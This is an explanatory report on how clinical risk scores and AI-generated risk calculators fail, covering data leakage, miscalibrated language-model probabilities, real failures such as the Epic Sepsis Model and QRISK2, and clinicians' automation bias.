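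AgentScore's checklist for acute kidney injury raises a similar doubt. It gives one point for high creatinine, and doctors diagnose the injury from a rise in creatinine. According to the appendix, the inputs could include tests from up to 245 hours after admission (possibly a misprint for 24). Some patients may therefore already have had the injury when the checklist predicted it.

Preventing leakage requires knowing how the hospital records its data. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, wanted to predict death in hospital from what was known 24 hours after admission, so they removed diagnoses that carried a discharge date. To predict whether an emergency patient would be admitted, they also removed administrative codes and personal details that staff record only for admitted patients. An agent working from a spreadsheet often can't tell when someone filled in a column. A column labelled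 "Antibiotics" could record a routine dose before the operation or treatment for the complication that the surgeon wants to predict. The surgeon has to notice this problem and explain it to the agent.

Agents also make it easy to try many formulas on the same patients and keep the best one. Suppose the surgeon's agent tries 20 unrelated formulas on those 400 operations, and none has any predictive value. By chance, the best of the 20 will have an AUROC of about 0.62 on average. With 100 formulas, the best will reach about 0.67. A surgeon who sees only the winner could easily mistake it for a modest but useful score.

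AgentScore also makes many attempts, but it doesn't use its test patients' data to propose rules, choose them or set the threshold. The surgeon could do the same by keeping some records where the agent can't open them. But with only 20 complications, a quarter of the records would contain about five. Bootstrapping would make better use of the data, provided the agent reran its whole search on each bootstrap sample.

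### Probabilities that a model simply states

A user can skip the score and ask a model directly for the patient's risk. Lee and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence on how accurate these estimates are. They tested MedJev, a small open model adapted to medical notes, on records from a US hospital. They used the probability the model assigned to the answer "yes" instead of asking it to write a percentage, so their results are only indirect evidence about what a chatbot would write.

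For death in hospital, MedJev's AUROC was 0.926, compared with 0.902 for a conventional machine learning model trained on local patients. MedJev was good at picking out the sicker patients, but its average predicted risk of death was 31.2%, twelve times the actual death rate of 2.6%.

The researchers then recalibrated its predictions with local data. The table shows the average gap between predicted and observed risk before and after recalibration.

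| Outcome | AUROC | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.926 | 29 percentage points | 1 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 0.688 | 19 | 3 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 | 27 | 2 |
| Admission, predicted at emergency triage | 0.745 | 15 | 4 |

For deaths, 50 local patients were enough to reduce the gap to about 3 points. That sample would include only one or two deaths on average, so it can correct the overall level but gives little information about the risks of the sickest patients. MedJev's developers had also adapted it with notes from the same hospital database, which may have made its results look better. Qwen3.5-9B, the general model that MedJev is built on, had a similar AUROC for deaths (0.899) and an even larger gap (43 points).

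In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), which tested GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model, the predictions were often too high throughout one task and too low throughout another, so a user can't fix the problem by always halving the answer. Many studies would miss such errors. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most work on predicting risk with clinical language models focuses on discrimination, with little attention to calibration.

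The risk a model gives can also change with details that should make no difference. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four models to score the risk that a psychiatric patient would need to go into hospital. They invented 50 patients and added up to 50 irrelevant facts to each, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate. They worded the request in four ways and ran each version five times, for a total of 44,000 runs.

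GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from their starting values as the number of irrelevant facts increased, whichever wording the researchers used. The number of facts had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores, but the wording changed how stable they were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly affected under the neutral wording. The patients had no real outcomes, so the study could measure the scores' stability but not their accuracy. The researchers also told the models to leave out baseline risk, so the scores weren't true probabilities.

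The order of the facts may matter too. Bateni and Abdolali gave several language models notes about the children with suspected appendicitis and asked for a yes-or-no diagnosis. They then swapped the two halves of each note and asked again. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Regensburg, original | Regensburg, swapped | Düsseldorf, original | Düsseldorf, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
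| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 62.4% | 70.8% | 79.7% |
| o3-pro | 75.2% | 51.5% | 72.4% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3% | 58.4% | 70.4% | 76.1% |

Swapping the halves made all three models worse at one hospital and better at the other, so neither order is clearly better. The order may not be the only cause of these changes, because a small language model had rewritten each version of the notes separately, and about 3% of the facts were wrong or missing in the samples the researchers checked.

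Getting the same answer of 12% each time a model is asked for a risk doesn't show that 12% is correct. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that models explaining risks in ordinary language were generally consistent but poorly calibrated. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of words such as "unlikely", found that consistency and calibration were only loosely related.

Asking for an explanation may not help much either. *TRIAGE* (2026) found that when models explained a prediction, they usually argued for one outcome instead of weighing the evidence on both sides. The study also compared asking a model to state a probability once with asking it for a yes-or-no answer many times and using the share of yeses. Repeated questions gave better results only after about 30 answers, far more than a doctor is likely to collect for one patient.

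Language models can learn to state reasonable risks if they are trained on good ones. Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *From Hazard Functions to Language Space*, fitted a Cox model, a standard statistical method for predicting when an event will happen, to data on heart attack patients, then trained a small language model to write out the same risks. On new patients, the language model ranked risk almost as well as the Cox model (0.756 against 0.766 on a measure similar to the AUROC), with slightly worse calibration. It took far more resources to train and could do no better than the Cox model it learned from.

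## How have risk scores failed in real use?

Risk scores have failed in use because their makers chose the wrong outcome or the wrong patients, because software supplied the wrong inputs, and because hospitals kept using outdated formulas. Teams of people made all of these scores, usually with far more data and staff than the maker of an ad hoc calculator has, yet the faults lasted three to 14 years before anyone exposed or corrected them.

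### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software runs the patient records of many US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis. The model used a form of logistic regression to recalculate each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

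Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not supplied any of the data Epic used to develop it. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, and calibration was poor too. The table shows the results of triggering an alert at a score of 6 or more.

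| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already treating most of the flagged patients who had sepsis, and only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. That is 38 alerts for each patient whom a warning might have helped.

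Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the alert setting hypothetical and said such a low threshold suits a team screening many patients, while ward doctors and nurses need a higher one. But a committee at the hospital had chosen a threshold of 6 for its real alerts, and Epic's own recommended range was 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Epic's better point was that the model would probably have caught the 183 patients. Whether that justifies 38 alerts for each of them depends on how much staff time a hospital can spare.

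The gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures came largely from how Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so it could do well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

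Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered by changing only which of the model's predictions they counted across 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
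| Also before any sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, which comes closest to the situation where a warning is useful, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Part of the drop may be because less data is available early in a stay. Accuracy also differed among the nine hospitals in a study of more than 800,000 encounters, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

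The alerts may still have helped in some hospitals, even though the score ranked patients poorly. In a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the alerts. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so involving pharmacists may have helped as much as the score did.

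In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many decision trees and can be tuned to a hospital's own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had tuned it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. However, to catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so neither could safely have copied the other's setting. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

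The new version's AUROC also depends on whether researchers evaluate it per patient or per prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the untuned model silently at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. When they checked every hour whether the current score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC averaged 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Doctors see alerts one at a time, so the hourly figure better describes their experience.

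The Michigan study took three years to appear, although it needed only ten months of hospital records. Any large hospital could have run the model silently for a few months and compared its scores with patients' outcomes, excluding predictions made after treatment began. The model remained in use after the study appeared. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

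### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use risk scores to choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the score's inputs and results as well as the patients' health records, which outside researchers rarely obtain. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients enrolled between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

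The score predicted a patient's medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, and did not use race. Its predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers such as transport, childcare and mistrust of doctors kept Black patients from getting care.

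This score would have passed a normal external validation, because it predicted its chosen outcome well in both groups. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with a different outcome, the patients' actual illnesses. They published their results four to six years after the hospital used the scores.

The study's best-known figure, an increase in the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. A real formula would probably produce a smaller increase. When the researchers trained new formulas on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group for the formula that predicted cost and 26.7% for the one that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The second formula was worse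 at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first.

Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, owned the score. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that New York's regulators told the company to stop using the score or produce evidence against the study. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost", and that a doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most in choosing people for such programmes.

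The hospital's data give little support to that second argument. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the sickest among them would have produced 26.9%, so the doctors corrected only a small part of the problem.

### The UK liver transplant score

The UK's score for allocating donated livers has a related fault, caused by its time horizon. In 2018 a national scheme replaced a system that offered livers region by region. When a liver becomes available, a computer uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to predict how long each person on the waiting list would live with and without that liver. The difference is the Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

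Young patients should do well on such a score, because they could gain decades of life. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the formula counts only the next five years. Its developers chose that period because data on longer survival were not readily available. The table applies the five-year limit to two invented patients.

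| Patient | Would live without a transplant | Would live with one | Years gained | Years gained that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 years | 33 years | 30 | 2 |
| Aged 62 | 1 year | 13 years | 12 | 4 |

The younger patient gains far more years of life but gets half the score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Doctors could not override the score, and patients had no right to appeal it.

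A patient group pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It became widely known only in November 2023, when the newspaper reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient. She had used a web app that a surgeon had built to calculate the score, and discovered how the score treated younger people. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2024 study that confirmed the bias.

The score also predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. The developers had used one source of data for patients with cancer and another for everyone else, and the two groups probably differed in other ways. For most of the first three years, the scheme rarely offered livers to patients with cancer. The developers corrected this in 2022 but kept the five-year limit. Entering the same invented patient twice, with and without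 cancer, would have revealed the mistake before the scheme started.

The score also has real achievements. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how its developers simulated the scheme on patients whose records they had not used to build it. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the previous system, though they suspect this is because it identifies urgent need better and shares livers nationally. A reader who objected to their article argued that any system for allocating a scarce organ needs rules, and that the old system also used a statistical formula.

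The criticism of the five-year limit still holds despite these defences. The scheme's stated aim was to maximise the years of life gained, not to put the most urgent patients first regardless of age. A society could reasonably choose the second aim, but the limit changed the scheme's aim because of which data happened to be available.

### QRISK2: a sound score in faulty software

QRISK2 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and family doctors in the UK used it to decide whom to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The company TPP built a faulty version into SystmOne, its patient record system, although the published formula and the calculator on the QRISK2 website were correct.

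SystmOne saved doctors time by filling in the QRISK2 calculator from the patient's record. It had to translate the diagnoses because it stored them in a different set of codes from the one QRISK2 used. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), some codes were missing from the tool and others were translated incorrectly. If a diagnosis had no matching code, the calculator could treat the patient as not having the disease. Doctors who cleared the pre-filled boxes and entered the information themselves got the right score.

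TPP found the errors in April 2016, after they had affected scores for seven years. Management in Practice reports that the regulator, the MHRA, heard about the problem on 26 April and that practices received a letter on 11 May. By 9 June, TPP had fixed the tool, according to the MHRA (2016). TPP estimated that the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices.

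Most of the errors were small, and the MHRA considered the overall risk low. The errors mattered most for patients near a treatment threshold. The guideline threshold for offering statins fell from 20% to 10% in 2014. Under the lower threshold, a patient with a true risk of 11% and a displayed risk of 9% might have gone without treatment. A doctor quoted by Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, worried about harm from both undertreatment and overtreatment, including side effects in patients who had taken statins they did not need.

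Correcting the software did not always show what treatment a patient should have had. *In full*, a letter by Geddes from NHS England to practices, discusses patients who were taking statins but whose new score was below 10%. The statin had lowered their cholesterol, one of the score's inputs, so nobody could tell whether their risk would have been above 10% without the drug. The letter suggested these patients could stay on the statin, or try stopping it and have their risk checked every year.

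In 2009, a tester could have found the fault by letting SystmOne fill in the calculator for a varied set of patients, entering the same patients' data by hand, and comparing the results. Checking the formula alone would not have revealed the fault, because the formula was correct.

TPP could list the affected patients because the old scores were saved in the patients' records, and the health service could trace people who had moved to another practice. A surgeon who found a similar mistake in an AI-written web page would usually have no such list, because the page displays a percentage without saving anything unless its maker asked for a log.

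### Race terms in kidney and childbirth calculators

Software can correctly compute a formula that the medical profession has already rejected. Several US equations for kidney function raised the result for Black patients by 16% to 21%, according to The Root. A higher result means healthier kidneys. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that this could delay a transplant because US patients can start to build up waiting time only when their kidney function falls below 20 mL/min/1.73 m². If a Black patient's result was 18 without the race adjustment, a 16% increase made it 20.9, and the patient could not start building up waiting time until their kidneys got worse.

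The 2009 CKD-EPI equation for estimating kidney function included a race term. A task force set up by two US kidney organisations in 2020 recommended an equation without race. The national transplant network required one for new patients in 2022, but this did not help people already on the waiting list. From January 2023, a further policy, described in OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, required hospitals to restore the waiting time Black patients had lost.

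By June 2025, more than 21,000 kidney transplant candidates had received credit for extra waiting time under a race-neutral kidney function policy, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026). The article summarises a study of 181,000 adults that linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The study was not randomised, so other changes in those years may have contributed to the increase.

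*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* looked at 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 got waiting time back, while 104 could not because their old test results were missing. Nine had already died.

A US childbirth calculator from 2007 had a similar term. Women who have had a caesarean can plan another one or attempt a vaginal birth, and the calculator estimated the chance that an attempt would succeed. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* describes how it gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances. Some doctors saw 60% as a dividing line. According to *Automating Racism*, women below 60% who attempted a vaginal birth had twice the complications of women with similarly low scores who planned a caesarean. If the race term lowered a woman's estimate from 65% to 55%, it could therefore steer her towards surgery. The calculator's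 makers removed race and ethnicity in 2021.

The main argument for removing race from risk scores is that race is a social category that stands in for factors such as poverty or worse care. A formula that includes race can make the effects of past inequality a reason to treat future patients differently. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment* adds that versions of the childbirth calculator adapted for other countries left race out, and that race proved unimportant there.

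The main argument against removing race from a formula is that doing so can make it less accurate. If an outcome differs between groups for any reason, a formula that ignores the difference can give estimates that are too high for one group and too low for another. The 2021 kidney equation gives Black patients lower estimates of kidney function than the 2009 one did, which helps them reach the transplant list sooner but can also lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose that was right. Other patients get higher estimates, which can have the opposite effects.

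An estimate of a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean can do harm if it is too low or too high. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that Black and Latina women had more severe complications after a planned repeat caesarean than after a vaginal birth, which suggests that discouraging them from attempting a vaginal birth could do harm. But women can choose only to attempt one. If the attempt fails, they have an unplanned caesarean, and the study's highest estimated risk of severe complications was for Black women who had an unplanned caesarean.

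Removing race from a score also doesn't make it fair by itself. The cost-based score for care programmes was unfair even though it never used race. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* makes the same point about SOFA, a score for how ill a patient is. SOFA doesn't include race, but its errors in predicting deaths could divert resources away from Black patients.

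The case for removing the race term is strongest for the transplant list, where the term delayed Black patients' access to a scarce treatment by years. The case is less clear for the childbirth calculator. For both, it is useful to compare predictions with outcomes in each group, close to the threshold at which doctors change what they do. Someone copying a published formula can more simply check whether the profession has replaced it.

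### Why a failure of an AI-written calculator would be hard to detect

The failures that came to light in 2026, such as the stroke calculators built on Kaggle data, involved models that researchers had published. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi found no incident traced to a vibe-coded clinical tool. The history of the older scores suggests that such an incident could easily go unrecognised.

Researchers found the flaws in the sepsis model and the cost-based score by comparing thousands of stored scores with medical records. An ad hoc calculator may have only one user and no stored scores. Suppose a surgeon uses one for 40 patients a year, and it gives an average risk of 5% when the true risk is 10%. The surgeon would expect two complications a year and see four on average. But even if the true risk were 5%, four or more would occur in about one year out of seven, so the surgeon could reasonably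 attribute the extra complications to chance.

A single case is weak evidence of whether a risk calculator is accurate. If the calculator shows a 4% risk and the patient has the complication, the prediction may still have been right, because four in every hundred such patients should have it. The surgeon would report the calculator as the cause only if they suspected the software rather than the disease or the operation. The hospital would be more likely to record the event as a surgical complication.

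In the QRISK2 case, there was also a correct calculator to compare against, and a company was responsible for the software. A score that an AI model devised from memory has no correct version to compare against. If the surgeon shared the link, there may be no record of who is still using the page.

### Four causes of failure

An ad hoc calculator can fail for any of the reasons these scores did, though some reasons apply only to certain kinds of calculator. The Epic and liver scores appear twice because each had two separate faults.

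| Cause | Cases | Check that would have caught it | Does an ad hoc calculator share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Cost instead of illness; five years of survival instead of a lifetime; sepsis dated from the doctor's actions | Test the score against the outcome that matters for the decision | Yes, especially if the user fits a formula to whichever column the spreadsheet has |
| Wrong population | Epic's first sepsis model at new hospitals; the liver score's separate data for patients with cancer | Validate on local patients; change one fact about an invented patient | Yes, unless someone has tested it on patients like the user's |
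| Coding error | QRISK2 in SystmOne | Compare automatic results with manual entry for the same patients | Yes, though errors in translating records arise only if the page reads them |
| Outdated formula | Race terms in the kidney and childbirth calculators | Compare the formula with current guidelines, and repeat the check regularly | Yes, if the AI model codes a published score from memory or nobody updates the page |

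## Can a clinician spot a faulty calculator?

A clinician can spot some faults, such as a wrong cut-off or a missing time horizon, by looking at a risk calculator, but can't tell that way whether its percentages are right for their own patients. In experiments, doctors who received wrong AI advice often followed it, sometimes when the facts of the case contradicted it.

Oversight of AI tools often relies on the clinician who reads the result. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors. The policy makes physicians "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI, but acknowledges that they may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its answer. For some software, one test in US device law is also whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation.

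### What a clinician can check by looking

A careful reader could usually find signs of a coding error or an outdated formula. They could also tell that a calculator predicts the wrong outcome if the page names that outcome. But a calculator built on data from the wrong patients can have no visible faults.

| Possible fault | How a clinician could find it |
|---|---|
| Blank input or wrong units | Compare the entries with the patient's record |
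| Wrong cut-off or missing item | Compare the rules with the original study |
| Mistake in the arithmetic | Work out a few patients by hand |
| No stated outcome or time horizon | Read the labels on the page |
| Invented or outdated source | Open the source and look for a newer version |
| Risks too high or too low | Compare predictions with outcomes in many patients |
| Poor fit to local patients | Do the same with local patients |

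The first five checks are fairly quick for a points score such as CURB-65. They take longer for a formula with weights such as 0.038, which is one reason Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues favour short checklists with one point per item. A doctor can work through one at the bedside without software and can spot oddities such as AgentScore's creatinine rule, which can subtract a point as a patient's kidneys get worse.

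Checking the source can take much longer than opening it. Ashoo divides the job into three checks: that the source exists and contains the claim, that the model interpreted it correctly, and that the conclusion follows and suits the patient. An AI-devised score could have an accurate citation for every risk factor and still fail the last check, because no study tested the total. Asking the model where the points came from may not settle this either, because the model writes its explanation the same way it writes the score, and the explanation may not describe how it chose the points.

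A visible fault can go unnoticed for a long time. Doctors had SystmOne's pre-filled QRISK2 boxes on their screens for seven years before TPP found the errors.

### What no inspection reveals

Suppose two web pages estimate the risk of a complication with the same inputs and weights, but the constant in one formula is lower by 1. One page could show 27% and the other 12% for the same patient. Both pages rank patients in the same order, and the risk on each changes sensibly when the surgeon changes the age or ticks "frail". A clinician therefore can't tell from either page which percentage is right. EuroSCORE's constant was wrong by about this much after ten years of use.

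Experience with a badly calibrated calculator may even increase a clinician's trust in it. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a model that predicts which thyroid cancers won't respond to radioactive iodine. The model had an AUROC of nearly 0.90 on patients from elsewhere, but only about 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. A doctor using it would find that patients with high predicted risks tended to have resistant cancers, and could reasonably conclude that it worked.

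The same fault can develop after a hospital starts using a calculator. *Validation is not enough* followed clinical AI systems in use and described "silent calibration failure". In two of the systems, the AUROC stayed close to its original value in the early months, although the calibration slope and intercept had already moved. Staff would still have seen patients ranked in a plausible order.

### Automation bias

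The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or overlook a problem that the system didn't flag. A doctor using a risk calculator might operate because the calculated risk is falsely low, or stop looking for signs of deterioration because the page shows "low risk".

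The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI system is rarely wrong, and so miss the few errors it makes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan for automation bias. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

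Physicians given accurate suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, including three in which the second group also got correct advice, so the loss on the other three was probably about twice as large. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants used the suggestions, although they didn't have to.

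Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes one of the planted errors. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease of the junction between nerves and muscles. The suggested diagnosis was ALS, a fatal disease, and the suggestion cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case notes. A physician could have caught this error by reading the page. Bihorac also notes that every participant took the course, so the trial can't show how much the training helped.

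Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

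### Do explanations and citations help?

Explanations have done little to protect clinicians from wrong advice. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 US clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and an ordinary AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, according to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Bihorac reports that showing clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss.

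In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students and found that misleading written explanations from AI made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The effect on doctors could be smaller because they know more than students. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations did not significantly help 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans either. The AI prediction alone raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding an explanation brought it to 88.5%.

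A citation seems to have a stronger effect than an explanation, and that effect can help or harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about cases with and without a language model. Their overall accuracy was 70.8% without the model and 82.6% with it. The table shows what they did when their answer differed from the model's.

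| Situation | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, advice right: adopted the advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, advice wrong: kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

The citation may not explain the whole difference if the cited advice was also more convincing in other ways. The result is still worrying for AI-written calculators, because a general model can easily add "Based on" and the name of a published study to the bottom of a page.

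### AgentScore's clinician panel

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also asked 18 clinicians to judge AgentScore's checklists, which a language model proposes and patient data help to select. The researchers told them to assume that the scores they were comparing were equally accurate. The clinicians judged AgentScore's checklists closer to the style of clinical guidelines 85% of the time.

That instruction makes sense for a study of format, since it stops clinicians from guessing about accuracy. It also means that the 85% measures appeal, not validity. The panel would presumably have liked the format just as much if the cut-points had been wrong. By the researchers' own definition, a score that is ready for use must have short, clear and memorable rules, as well as acceptable discrimination and calibration in the patients it is meant for. Clinicians can judge the rules by reading the checklist,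 but they need patient data to assess discrimination and calibration.

Doctors are more likely to use a short checklist in a familiar format, and they can check its arithmetic. But the format could also make a bad score more persuasive, and a general model can produce a tidy list of six items for any outcome the user names.

### How clinicians' and chatbots' errors combine

A late 2026 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine argues that the reasoning errors of doctors and AI models stack up rather than cancel out, according to *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026). If their mistakes were unrelated, each could catch many of the other's.

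A doctor's opinion can shape the model's answer. Bihorac describes a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases. Some gave their opinion first, and others saw the AI model's first. The two groups had similar reasoning scores, 82% and 85%. But in an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the model's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% when it had not.

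A surgeon who thinks an operation is safe might ask for an ad hoc calculator "for low-risk day surgery" and not think to include frailty. If the calculator then shows a 2% risk, the surgeon may take it as independent support for the belief that the operation is safe, even though that belief shaped the request.

In a review in JAMA Internal Medicine, W. Michael Brode recommends that clinicians form their own assessment before they consult AI. This preserves a second opinion, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is mixed. In one experiment, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI system became less and less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. With a calculator, making an estimate first would help most with large errors. A surgeon who had written down "about 5%" would question a result of 40%, but probably not one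 of 10%, even though it is double the estimate.

### When clinicians do catch errors

Some trials found little harm from wrong AI advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial with 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses. Only 12 changed from right to wrong because the reader adopted the model's error, while 477 changed from wrong to right.

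Total harm was low mostly because the model was wrong in only 120 cases. In 81 of those, the reader had already been wrong without AI and the final diagnosis matched the model's error. So a reader who had been right saw a wrong prediction in at most 39 cases, and switched to the wrong answer in 12 of them (at least 31%). The physicians in the citation study gave up a right answer at a similar rate, about 35% overall. Across all 120 wrong predictions, the reader's final diagnosis differed from the model's only 27 times, so the low harm depended on the model's accuracy, which cannot be assumed for an untested calculator.

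Doctors may also rely on AI less in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. This is evidence that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show how doctors would respond to a wrong one. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* adds that researchers often design written cases to lure people into a predictable error, so these cases show that a bias can occur but not how often it does.

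Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an analysis of 106 experiments in which human review improved results where people outperformed the AI system and worsened them where they did not. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer to an AI output more as it gets harder to corroborate.

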